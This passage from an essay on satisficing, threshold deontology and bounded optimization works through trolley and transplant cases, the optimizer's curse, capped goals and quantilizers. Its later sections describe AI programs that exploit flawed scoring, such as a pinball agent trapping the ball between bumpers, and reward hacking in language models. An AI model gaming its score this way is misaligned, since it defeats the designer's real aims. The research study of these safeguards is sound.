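The multiplier is a simple form of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a sliding scale, on which the more serious a wrong is, the more must be at stake to justify it. The encyclopedia notes that such a theory may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts. A fixed cutoff does not depend on how serious the wrong is, but both the cutoff and the multiplier require someone to choose a number.

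Ellis describes a series of cases in which terrorists will kill some hostages unless you murder somebody else. Most threshold deontologists would say that you must not commit the murder to save one hostage but may do so to save 400. They need to explain why the murder becomes permissible at one number and not another. Saying that fifty deaths are much worse than two does not explain why fifty is enough. Appealing to good judgement doesn't help either, unless the judgement is based on something.

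A common reply is that the boundary is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Ellis accepts that the change from wrong to right might be gradual, but he thinks a range needs a justification as much as a point does. Someone has to explain why the change happens between 50 and 60 hostages and not between 7 and 20. Agreement can't settle which murders are permissible the way it settles which colours we call orange, because a person must be able to criticize the moral views of their own group.

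Ellis compares this with speed limits, which exist to reduce the risk to life. Because we know this aim, we have some idea when a driver may exceed the limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. He suggests treating moral requirements as rules with an aim too. The aim would give a rough range for the cutoff, and people could pick a number within it. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but it gives up the idea that killing is wrong in itself, which distinguished the constraint from a policy for reducing harm.

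*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd 2018) describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's related worry that a cutoff is an ad hoc addition to save the theory from counterexamples. The Stanford encyclopedia reports a strange consequence that Alexander also noticed. Suppose the cutoff is fifty and forty-nine people are in danger. The agent may not kill someone to save them. But if she makes the emergency worse by pulling a fiftieth person into danger, she may then kill someone to save them all.

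Constraints that can be overridden may lead to an odd result even without large numbers. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) argues that two acts could each be wrong even though doing both is permissible. Suppose one lever causes Ann 1 unit of pain and spares Ben 2, and another causes Ben 1 unit of pain and spares Ann 2. If it is wrong to hurt one person for a somewhat larger benefit to another, the agent may not pull either lever alone. Pulling both leaves Ann and Ben each better off by 1, so doing so seems permissible. Huemer thinks consequentialism offers the most natural solution. A deontologist could instead judge the two acts as a single plan that benefits both people, but would then have to say when separate acts count as one plan.

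### What satisficing still contributes

An agent does not necessarily have to kill when a constraint no longer applies. Ellis describes the murder that saves 400 hostages as permissible, "perhaps even required". Once the constraint no longer applied, a maximizer would have to commit the murder, whereas a satisficer might be allowed to refuse.

A threshold on outcomes cannot easily provide that permission. If letting 400 hostages die is good enough when the alternative is murder, it is also good enough when the agent could save them with a phone call, because the constraint no longer distinguishes the two cases. An effort ceiling can distinguish them if the murder would take more willpower than morality can require and the phone call would not. But the Stanford encyclopedia notes that permissions to do less than the best may have cutoffs too, so the agent may lose the right to refuse if enough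 people are in danger.

Below the cutoff, the constraint alone protects the victim. Vallentyne acknowledges an objection that satisficing without constraints permits people to mistreat others for their own benefit much more often than maximizing does. He answers it by adding rights rather than raising the threshold. One agent's satisficing also doesn't restrain other people. The encyclopedia suggests that satisficers may need constraints to protect them from maximizers.

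Satisficing can, however, give an agent less reason to look for ways around a constraint. Someone who must do the most good the rules allow has a reason to look for killings that the rules don't quite forbid. The legal scholar Leo Katz calls this kind of manoeuvre "avoision". For example, if the rule forbids only intentional killing, an agent might find another purpose for the same act and claim that the death was a side effect. A satisficer who has done enough good has no duty to search for such loopholes. If she finds one, the satisficing part of her theory still permits her to use it.

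The combined view also leaves Mary free to let people die unnecessarily. The constraint forbids her from shooting Bob or throwing him off the bridge. But with a threshold of 9 survivors, she may still throw the light sandbag and let two passengers die, because letting them fall does not violate their right against being killed. To require the heavy sandbag, the view would also need a condition like Turri's or Chappell's.

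## Capped goals and limited search as safeguards

Mary knows that the heavy sandbag will stop the trolley, and the surgeon knows that the transplants will work, but people who propose real sacrifices have to estimate the benefits and may be wrong. That uncertainty gives satisficers their strongest argument for holding back, because an agent who searches for the best-looking plan tends to find one that looks better than it is.

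### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three plans would all do no good, and an analyst's estimate of each is independently 1 unit too high or 1 unit too low, with equal probability. The estimates are correct on average, but the analyst recommends the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate is +1 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. The recommended plan's estimate therefore averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although its true value is 0.

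Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options again have a true value of 0, but the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the chosen option is then 0.85 too high on average. With thirty such options, it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The excess grows slowly as options are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) for N options, which is about 5.3 for a million.

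The bias is smaller when one option really is much better than the others. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the excess falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from one in three to 73 percent and 98 percent in the same two cases. The curse is therefore worst when an agent chooses among plans of similar merit that it can't measure well.

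Karnofsky's warning about maximizing was partly about having the wrong goal, but the optimizer's curse affects even agents with the right goal, including satisficers. An agent who accepts the first plan with an estimated value of at least 1 also tends to pick plans it has overestimated. If every plan is really worth 0, the estimate for the accepted plan is about 1.5 too high on average, compared with 0.85 for a maximizer choosing among three plans. But the satisficer's average error stays the same however many plans it could examine, while the maximizer's keeps rising. Satisficing therefore helps most when the agent can search through a very large number of plans.

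### Why a harmful plan deserves special suspicion

The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the best decision available may be to choose a plan the agent has overestimated. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal simulated this in *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026) with thirty charitable programmes, whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for fifteen "grounded" programmes and 200 for fifteen "speculative" ones. The two groups were equally good on average, yet a speculative programme had the highest estimate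 93 percent of the time, and it was usually not the best programme. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes and funded the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who chose the highest estimate overall.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate V with a prior guess μ, made before the evaluation:

corrected value = α × V + (1 − α) × μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

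α is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2 for the speculative ones. If the prior guess is that a programme does nothing, a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded one's to count as equally good. After this correction, titotal's simulated donor chose correctly between the two groups about 75 percent of the time.

A plan to sacrifice people usually combines a nearly certain harm with a speculative benefit. Suppose one plan would kill 20 people and save an estimated 60, while a harmless plan would save an estimated 30. On these estimates, the harmful plan is better, with a net 40 lives saved against 30. If we multiply its benefit by 0.2 because it is speculative, and the harmless plan's by 0.8 because it is grounded, the benefits fall to 12 and 24. We still count the 20 deaths in full, so the harmful plan's net value falls to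 −8.

The correction also weakens the zealot's argument that a large enough benefit can justify any sacrifice, because larger claimed benefits are usually harder to verify. If the zealot claims ten times the benefit, 600 lives, and the errors are also ten times as large, α falls from 0.2 to 1/401. The corrected estimate is then about 1.5 lives instead of 12. This result depends on the shapes of the distributions, and titotal notes that the curse is weaker if extreme true effects are common. An agent who believes there are rare chances to do enormous good will therefore discount such claims less.

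A maximizer can refuse the harmful plan without satisficing, by correcting its estimates and choosing the plan with the highest corrected value. The case for a cap or a limited search therefore depends on how well agents can make that correction in practice. An agent seldom knows how widely the plans' true values vary or how widely its errors do, and similar plans may share the same errors. GiveWell multiplies the effect found in a study of deworming by 0.13 because it doubts that the result would hold up elsewhere, but it makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse.

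Ordinary checks may not reveal the problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no method could produce more employment than random assignment. A published matching algorithm, evaluated in the usual way, still appeared to raise employment by about 60 percent. Studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent.

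The usual safeguard is to choose a policy using one half of the data and evaluate it using the other. This removes errors due to chance, but models built from the two halves can share the same systematic bias. Bastani and colleagues showed that the false gains can persist even when the models predict accurately on past data. The real programme may still have benefits, and its developers responded with new estimates that do not rely on such models. For someone planning a sacrifice, a second estimate is therefore little help if it relies on the same assumptions as the first.

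Another response is to demand stronger evidence. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing policies by trading off their expected benefit against the statistical confidence that they improve on current practice. Under such a method, a plan with a huge but poorly supported benefit, such as a revolution that nobody can test beforehand, could lose to a plan with a modest benefit and good evidence.

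### Three ways to cap a goal

Bounded optimization covers any design that caps the value an agent can gain from a goal or limits how hard it searches for better options. Caps on value can take several forms, which differ greatly in which sacrifices they allow.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described an agent that wants paperclips and is content once the expected number reaches 9, so it can stop when it is 90 percent sure it has made ten. The post is mainly about whether such an agent would turn itself into a maximizer, but the discussion below it revealed an ambiguity in the goal.

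One commenter observed that this agent in effect maximizes min(E[clips], 9), where E means the expected value. It would therefore accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ clips, since the expected number is 10. The commenter suggested capping each outcome before averaging, which gives E[min(clips, 9)]. The gamble is then worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent would rather make nine clips for certain. Another commenter described an agent that gets a value of 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and so maximizes its chance of exceeding the threshold.

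Suppose the gamble saves lives instead of making clips, but the agent has to kill one person to take it. The expected value is 10 − 1 = 9, which still reaches the target, so an agent with a cap on expected value may kill. If each outcome is capped at 9 instead, the gamble is worth almost exactly −1, and the agent must refuse as long as doing nothing is an option and loses no lives. An agent that maximizes its chance of saving nine lives will also refuse if it has a more reliable way to save them. But if the gamble is its only chance, it has to kill, because a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success is greater than 0.

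Capping each outcome therefore guards against killing for a tiny chance of an enormous good. It protects people much less when success is already likely. Suppose a town of 1,000 people faces a flood, and 960 survivors count as good enough. An engineer can close a floodgate remotely, which works 98 percent of the time and saves everyone. If it fails, 50 people drown. She could raise the chance of success to 99 percent by forcing a bystander into the gate chamber to hold a lever, but he would certainly drown.

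| What the agent maximizes | Leaving the bystander alone | Sacrificing him | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors, with no cap | 999 | 998.5 | Leave him alone |
| Expected survivors, capped at 960 | 960 | 960 | Either |
| Expected value with each outcome capped at 960 | 959.8 | 959.89 | Sacrifice him |
| Chance of at least 960 survivors | 98% | 99% | Sacrifice him |

An ordinary maximizer spares the bystander because his certain death outweighs a 1 percent chance of saving 50 people. Under the two caps in the last rows, the engineer must kill him. If the gate closes, 999 survivors count as much as 1,000, so his death makes almost no difference on either measure, while any increase in the chance of success still counts.

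If the engineer maximizes the chance of success, she must also sacrifice more people whenever this makes success even slightly more likely, as long as success would still leave 960 alive. She could therefore have to kill up to 40 people to raise the chance from 99.99 to 99.991 percent. Armstrong mentions a harmless version of this, in which an agent with a capped goal obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made, because it no longer gains from having more clips but still gains from being more certain that it has enough.

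If the designer decides that a 98 percent chance is good enough, the engineer may leave the bystander alone, but she may also sacrifice him, since 99 percent is good enough too.

A better repair is to cap only the benefit and subtract any harm the agent does in full. If C is the cap, N is the number of people the agent kills and each killing counts as a loss of h, the agent maximizes

E[min(benefit, C)] − h × E[N].

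If the good an agent counts is capped at C and each killing counts as a harm of h, a plan certain to kill more than C/h people is never better than doing nothing, however much good it promises. For example, if C equals 100 lives and a killing counts the same as one life, the agent will never choose a plan certain to kill more than 100 people. This gives the zealot a fixed limit, which extra weight on each death could not do alone. But the surgeon may still kill one person to save five, since both numbers are far below the cap. The agent also has no reason to save a million people instead of 100, even when it could do so without harming anyone.

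### Quantilizers and their bound

A designer can also limit the agent's search without capping its goal. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10 percent if q = 0.1.

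Let D(a) be the probability of an action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains until the probabilities add up to 1. Since the remaining part has a total probability of q, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

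expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

The proof holds however the agent scores actions, and nobody has to list the harms in advance. Suppose surgeons in the transplant case kill the bystander 1 time in 10,000, and the agent copies their behaviour with q = 0.01. The chance of a killing is then at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. If killing gets the highest score, as it does when the score counts only survivors, the chance is exactly 1 in 100, whereas a maximizer would kill every time.

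The bystander is safer here because the quantilizer distinguishes between sufficiently good actions. It will not choose an action that never occurs in the trusted distribution, however good the consequences. It therefore departs from pure consequentialism by giving weight to what people normally do.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much the choice of q matters. A language model can give one of three answers, and a flawed scoring system ranks the rare third answer highest, although it is the least acceptable. The last two columns apply Taylor's method to these numbers.

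| Answer | Usual frequency | True acceptability | Score | Frequency with q = 0.5 | Frequency with q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | 96% | 0% |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 4% | 100% |

Without any selection, answering at the usual frequencies gives an average acceptability of about 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 raises this to 0.88, because it drops the mediocre second answer and rarely gives the third. Selecting much more strongly, with q = 0.02, lowers the average to 0.4, which is the same as for a maximizer and worse than with no selection.

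### Repeated decisions and bad examples

A 1 in 100 chance of killing someone is already alarming for a single decision. If the agent makes 100 independent decisions at that rate, the chance that it kills at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For people acting at the original rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance over 100 decisions would be about 1 percent.

The protection can disappear when a harmful plan has several steps. Suppose a plot needs three steps, each of which people independently take 1 time in 100, so they complete the plot 1 time in a million. If the agent applies q = 0.01 to each step separately, it may take every step with certainty. If it applies q = 0.01 once to the choice of a whole plan, it completes the plot at most 1 time in 10,000. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a single choice, and a whole plan covering a long period may be too complicated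 to evaluate.

MIRI reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choices, to extend the method to a policy for a whole sequence of decisions. It generalizes a treatment of repeated games that assumes the costs are independent, which looks doubtful for a plot whose steps are deadly only in combination.

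The bound also depends on people behaving well. Suppose an agent learns from officials in a regime who sacrifice someone in 1 decision out of 50. With q = 0.01 the bound is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. If the sacrifices get the highest scores, the agent will choose one every time. *When to use quantilization* notes more generally that teachers can leave some possible failures off their list, but not mistakes they often make themselves. Wars and revolutions are therefore poor sources of trusted behaviour.

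*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. When the risk is that an agent will sacrifice people, part of the answer has to come from ethics, because a designer must already have a view about which killings are wrong in order to decide whose behaviour the agent should copy.

### What tests and recent work add

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization gives a useful guarantee. He divided an action's real value into a part the designer wrote down and an unwritten part that shows only in human demonstrations. Suppose the unwritten part can only make an action worse than its score. If it lowers the value of the demonstrators' actions by at most k on average, it lowers the value of the quantilizer's actions by at most k/q on average, and no other strategy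 offers a better guarantee on overall performance. A missing rule against killing fits this description, because without the rule some killings score higher than their real value.

The guarantee is weaker in other situations. If the unwritten losses have a limit but the gains don't, either copying people or maximizing the score offers a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying people offers a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that neither has a limit in fully general tasks, since an action may have complex effects far into the future.

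Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks used in machine learning at the time. In one of them, a pinball program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, programs that maximized the score exploited flaws in the scoring, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat a program that just copied people in a task with a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two tasks. These early experiments support limiting optimization but give weaker support for using quantilizers to do it.

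More recent research considers language models, whose output people often improve by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse applies to these answers as it does to plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a pessimistic rule that marks down answers whose scores are uncertain. It also proves that if the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, even a perfect judge gains little from a longer search. The best of 100 answers is, on average, at most about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 at most about 4.3. An agent therefore gives up fairly little by ending a search early if extreme successes are as rare as this distribution implies.

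Limiting one kind of search may leave others open. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a language model's score: changing its internal parameters, selecting among its answers and rewriting its standing instructions. In a numerical example, the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring error lies. A safeguard that works for one method may therefore fail for another.

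The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that designers need to both limit optimization and improve the score. Optimizing less does not repair an unreliable score, and a reshaped score can still fail if the agent optimizes it too aggressively. In the transplant case, a score that counts only survivors ranks killing the bystander first, however briefly the agent searches. A short search makes the agent less likely to choose the killing, but the bystander's safety depends on how rarely surgeons kill people for their organs.

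## What happens to the threshold when doing more becomes cheap

Anyone who caps a goal or sets a threshold has to choose a level, and a level that suits a weak agent may not suit a strong one. In Mulgan's Magic Game, Achilles can end poverty by typing a larger number, so his only excuse for helping fewer people is that he has already done enough. As agents become more capable, more of their choices will resemble his.

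Tenenbaum (2015) states satisficing as a general rule of choice on which each set of options has its own cut-off, and an agent may choose any option at least as good as the one at the cut-off. This rule does not specify whether or how the cut-off should change when the agent gains better options, and the standards that satisficers have proposed differ on this.

### Four standards under growing ability

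Suppose a doctor hands out a drug that saves one life per dose. The worst she can do is save nobody. At first she can save up to 25 people, but better equipment raises the maximum to 100 and later to 1,000, with no extra effort. The value of an outcome is the number of people saved.

| Standard | Best is 25 | Best is 100 | Best is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 20 | required 20, shortfall 5 | required 20, shortfall 80 | required 20, shortfall 980 |
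| Shortfall of up to 10% of the range | required 22.5, shortfall 2.5 | required 90, shortfall 10 | required 900, shortfall 100 |
| Shortfall of up to 5 | required 20, shortfall 5 | required 95, shortfall 5 | required 995, shortfall 5 |
| Cost-based, when the best costs her nothing | required 25, shortfall 0 | required 100, shortfall 0 | required 1,000, shortfall 0 |

If the threshold stays fixed at 20 patients, it permits the doctor to throw away 980 doses once the hospital has 1,000. It also permits the much worse act of poisoning 980 patients, if nurses have already given out all the doses and the patients will recover unless she interferes. When the hospital could treat only 25 people, the same rule would have let her poison five.

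Effort-based standards, such as Turri's and Chappell's, require more good as helping takes less effort. Suppose 1,000 people are ill, a doctor has enough doses for all of them, and morality can require up to 20 units of effort from her. If saving each life takes 1 unit, Chappell's rule requires her to save 20 people. At 0.2 units per life it requires 100, and at 0.02 units it requires all 1,000. Under Weber's ratio, the requirement changes more abruptly. If the required return is 5 lives per unit of effort, the doctor may save nobody when each life takes 1 unit, but she must save everyone once the effort per life falls to 0.2 units.

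### Larger harms or required sacrifices

The dilemma in the table follows from the definitions alone. Let B be the value of the best available outcome and s(B) the permitted shortfall. Satisficing permits an agent who could leave the best outcome in place to do a pointless harm of size H whenever H ≤ s(B). As B grows, s(B) either grows without limit or stays below some ceiling S.

If the permitted shortfall from the best outcome grows without limit, any given harm becomes permissible once the agent is capable enough. If the shortfall stays below S, the agent must always achieve at least B − S, where B is the value of the best outcome. The agent must therefore sacrifice someone whenever the best outcome involves a sacrifice and every harmless option is more than S worse. As B grows, S becomes a smaller fraction of it, and the rule comes close to maximizing.

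Suppose the doctor can always reach 92 percent of the best outcome without harming anyone, but can reach the rest only by sacrificing a patient, whose death is already counted in the outcome's value. When the best outcome is worth 25, 100 or 1,000, her best harmless result is worth 23, 92 or 920. If the rule allows a shortfall of 5, she may refuse the sacrifice when the best is 25, because she falls short by only 2. Once her equipment raises the best to 100, she falls short by 8 and must sacrifice someone. A standard based on the burden to the agent requires the sacrifice even when the best is 25, if it is no burden to her.

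The 10 percent rule lets her refuse the sacrifice at every scale. But if the harmless option did only 88 percent as much good as the best one, the rule would require the sacrifice at every scale. And when she can save 1,000 people, it lets her save only 900 for no reason.

The fixed threshold is best at avoiding required sacrifices. A doctor who can harmlessly save 920 people never has to kill anyone to reach 20. Greater ability may even remove the conflict between saving patients and sparing a bystander, since a surgeon who could grow new organs wouldn't need the bystander's. A maximizer would then spare the bystander too, but a satisficer with a fixed threshold would be permitted to kill him for no reason.

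### How Simon's aspiration levels move

For Simon, the standard varies with circumstances. In his Nobel lecture, he reports the psychological finding that aspirations rise in a benign environment, where good alternatives are plentiful, and fall in a harsher one. He had used this idea in a 1953 memorandum, which became his 1955 paper, to answer two technical worries about his model. When satisfactory options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises until almost a single choice is left. When none turns up, the level falls, which ensures something will eventually count as satisfactory.

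According to the memorandum, an agent may also adjust by changing how many options it considers instead of changing its standard, looking at fewer when good ones are easy to find. So a more capable satisficer might raise its standard, or it might stop looking sooner.

Simon suggested in the lecture that an agent with adjusting aspirations might in the long run choose as well as an optimizer who counts the costs of search. The mathematics of search shows what this implies when those costs fall. Suppose each option's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and examining one costs k. The agent should stop at a level u where the expected gain from one more look equals its cost:

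(100 − u)² / 200 = k.

If each look subtracts 8 from the agent's payoff, the agent should accept anything worth 60 or more. The threshold rises to 80 when the loss per look is 2 and to 98 when it is 0.02, and it approaches 100 as the loss approaches zero. This kind of satisficing permits a shortfall only because searching reduces the payoff, so the permitted shortfall disappears when searching no longer does.

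Something like this has happened in business. Simon noted that American firms appeared to have cut their average inventories significantly after adopting formal procedures for calculating when and how much to reorder. Stock levels that managers had accepted when using rougher methods were no longer good enough once they could calculate better ones.

Simon's firm also takes the best of the satisfactory options it knows about. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later thought "best so far" summed up his idea better than "good enough". A doctor who followed Simon would not throw away doses she knew how to use.

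More computing power does not make every search feasible, however. Artinger and colleagues point out that chess has about 10^120 possible games, too many for any machine to check. In other decisions, such as planning a picnic, an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage, nobody can list everything that might happen. Even a very powerful agent will therefore often have Simon's reason to stop searching. But it no longer has that reason once it has found both the gun and the heavy sandbag.

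### Pettit's two theses and Slote's free snack

Philip Pettit, whose reply to Slote appeared in the same 1984 volume as Slote's paper, argued that satisficing can be justified when it saves computation or when a habit of moderation makes life go better. He also argued that choosing an option known to be worse without a reason of that kind is irrational.

The justifications Pettit accepted for satisficing weaken as an agent becomes more capable. Saving computation matters little to an agent with plenty to spare. A habit of moderation helps people who would otherwise be restless or greedy, but an agent with perfect self-control might not need it. So as doing more takes less effort, Pettit's charge of irrationality applies to more of the satisficer's choices.

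Slote's examples are strongest here because doing better in them already takes little or no effort. The snack is within reach of the desk, and the hero of the fairy tale could name a larger sum just as easily. If Pettit is right, the man who leaves the snack behaves irrationally, but few people would say that of him. On Pettit's view, if someone refilled the refrigerator every hour with things the man would enjoy, he should keep eating as long as each one left him slightly better off. A person who declines seems to understand something about enjoyment that the eater has missed.

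Slote can also give Pettit the reason he asked for. As Tucker reads him, Slote accepts that a moderate person always has some reason to take more, but thinks that not needing more is a reason against taking it. As the case of Achilles showed, this reason does not justify settling for less when other people are the ones who go without.

The wish raises another problem for maximizers, because there may be no largest sum the hero could ask for. Tucker describes a genie who offers any level of well-being, with no upper limit. Whatever you choose, you could have chosen better, so every choice is wrong under a rule that accepts only the best. The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts that any choice is irrational, while many others think you may pick some arbitrarily high level. Standards that measure the shortfall from the best outcome also fail, since there is no best outcome. A fixed threshold still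 gives an answer. This is an advantage for an agent of unlimited ability, but only in deciding how much to ask for. If one of the genie's offers met the threshold but included a pointless death, the threshold would permit that offer too.

### Tucker's defence of choosing less than the best

Tucker defends satisficing against the charge of irrationality, even for agents who know all their options and how those options rank.

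When an agent accepts less good because of something else she cares about, Tucker calls it motivated submaximization. She may do this because there is no best option, because she has a special tie to particular people, because she can't compare the goods at stake, or because the best option would violate someone's rights. In satisficing proper, nothing counts against the best option, and the agent aims at a certain amount of good purely for its own sake. Someone who learns to be content with less because it will make her happiest overall is not satisficing in this sense, since she still ultimately aims for the most happiness.

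Growing ability affects these motives differently. Effort becomes a weaker excuse as the work gets easier, but a bystander's right not to be killed does not depend on how quickly the surgeon can operate, though it may depend on how much is at stake. In a numerical example of Tucker's, the ban on torture justifies giving up to 100 units of good. An agent who could do 50 more units of good by torturing someone may therefore refuse. If the agent becomes able to do 1,000 more units that way, the ban no longer justifies refusing. A constraint with a fixed limit therefore protects people less from a powerful agent, unless the agent's harmless options improve as well.

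Pettit thought satisficing proper was irrational. Tucker reconstructs the objection as two claims, that you always have some reason to choose a better option and that you then need an opposing reason to choose anything else. Tucker accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because some reasons make an act reasonable without making the alternatives unreasonable. The pleasure of a snack, for example, may justify eating it without requiring you to. The great pain of an operation, by contrast, does require you to avoid it unless you have an opposing reason, such as saving your life.

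He proposes that the extra value of a better option justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only if the alternative is not good enough. For simplicity, he counts an option as good enough if the agent flourishes in it. He thinks critics who insist on an opposing reason are assuming what they need to prove.

Bradley objected that a satisficer has no reason at all for doing worse. Tucker answers with a choice between 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being. The nine million units are a very strong reason to choose the lesser option, even though they support the greater one just as well. A single reason can support either of two choices, as when a crude utilitarian may give 50 units of well-being to Joe or to Jack.

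Another objection is that a satisficer frustrates her own aims. Tucker replies that this is true only of someone who wants as much as possible. A person whose ultimate aim is at least nine million units gets what she wants from either option.

He says these replies leave a stalemate, because he knows of no good positive argument for satisficing. His example also makes the choice look harmless because the difference is only one unit in nine million, but the principle doesn't limit how large the difference can be. If the better option rises to ninety million units, the additional 81 million still justify choosing it but don't require it.

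This may be tolerable when the agent is deciding about her own life, but much less so when someone else bears the loss. Tucker replies to Bradley that Mary has a reason to shoot Bob, because ten people will survive. But throwing the heavy sandbag would save those ten people and Bob. Mary's reason supports both options equally, so she cannot use it to explain to Bob why she chose the gun.

### An agent that tires of nothing

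Standards based on the burden to the agent permit less than the best outcome only if the agent has something to lose. A machine that ran a hospital, never tired, and had no savings or projects of its own would have nothing to lose. Turri's condition would require it to bring about the best outcome, because nothing it could give up would have any personal importance to it. Chappell's rule would assign zero effort to everything it did, so every alternative would fall below the effort ceiling and only the best would be permissible. Weber's ratio would treat all its options as equally burdensome, so again only the best would be permissible.

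For this machine, all three repairs amount to maximizing. In the transplant case, a human surgeon may escape the duty to kill because killing would be too great a burden on him, but the machine feels no horror, so it would have to kill the patient.

Running a machine has costs, such as electricity and computing time, but they fall on the owner, and the value of the outcome already includes them. Counting them again as the machine's own burden would permit the machine to leave a patient to die to reduce its owner's electricity bill.

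A designer could instead count the effort a typical person would need, as Slater considered doing for human agents. The machine would then be allowed to refuse to kill the bystander, because most people would find that extremely hard. It would also be allowed to stop work when a person would be exhausted. But this fixes the threshold again, so the shortfall grows as the machine becomes able to do more. If morality can require a person to save at most 20 patients a day, a machine that could save 1,000 would be allowed to leave the other 980 to die.

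Chappell derives his ceiling from blame, which is also hard to transfer to a machine. If nobody can properly blame a machine, its ceiling has no basis. If the blame belongs to the people who run it, the burden that counts is presumably theirs, and asking the machine to help 1,000 patients takes them no more effort than asking it to help 20. They might still dread ordering it to kill someone, so the rule could excuse them from giving that order, though they would have less of an excuse if they had grown used to giving such orders.

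A designer could also make killing artificially burdensome for the machine. If the burden exceeded the ceiling, Chappell's rule would no longer require the machine to kill. But the designer would have chosen the size of that burden because killing is wrong, so the protection would come from the designer's moral view and not from any limit on what the machine can bear. As with Mary's aversion to killing, the rule would still permit the machine to kill the bystander. An agent able to change itself might also remove the burden.

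### A threshold set by what people are due

A threshold need not depend on how much of a burden helping is to the agent. Tucker (2021) argues in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing* that even God, a perfect being for whom helping takes no effort, may stop at enough. What counts as enough depends on the recipient. Tucker argues that a human life with one unit of pleasure and no pain would be bad, because humans ought to have more pleasure than that. Einstein, by contrast, could have been a little cleverer, but he didn't lack any intelligence he ought to have had.

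Tucker calls a life "fully good" when it has all the goodness it ought to have. God needs an opposing reason to leave anyone below that level, but not to decline to raise them further. Tucker starts from a medieval theory that badness is the absence of a goodness that something ought to have, and later argues that the threshold makes sense without the theology. He remarks that satisficing may suit divine ethics better than human ethics.

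For the doctor, this kind of threshold rises with need and stops rising when the need is met. If 1,000 people are ill and each is due a cure, she must treat all of them once she can do so without giving anything up. If her equipment could treat 10,000, she would still have to treat only those 1,000. Achilles would have to type in the total number of poor people if each of them is due a life out of poverty.

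This is the best candidate for a threshold that still works as an agent becomes more capable, because greater ability does not excuse a larger shortfall. But like the welfare floor, it allows the agent to take away benefits above the protected level.

It also does not settle the transplant case. Tucker allows that a sufficiently strong opposing reason can justify leaving someone deprived, and he discusses only the reasons that a creature's own well-being provides. On this view, the bystander and the five patients are all due their lives. To say that the surgeon may not kill the bystander to save the patients, we would need a claim about what people may do to each other, as well as one about how much each should have.

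### Goods that can run out of use

A simpler defence of stopping is that some goods are satiable, meaning that their value stops rising beyond some amount. In a town of 1,000 people where one dose of a vaccine gives lifelong protection, a doctor with 10,000 doses does no less good by stopping at 1,000. Once an agent can provide enough of such a good, being able to provide more does not raise the best value they can achieve. Stopping at that point achieves the best value, so there is no shortfall to permit.

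A maximizer would stop at the same point, so the defence shows that stopping can be right but not that anyone may choose less than the best.

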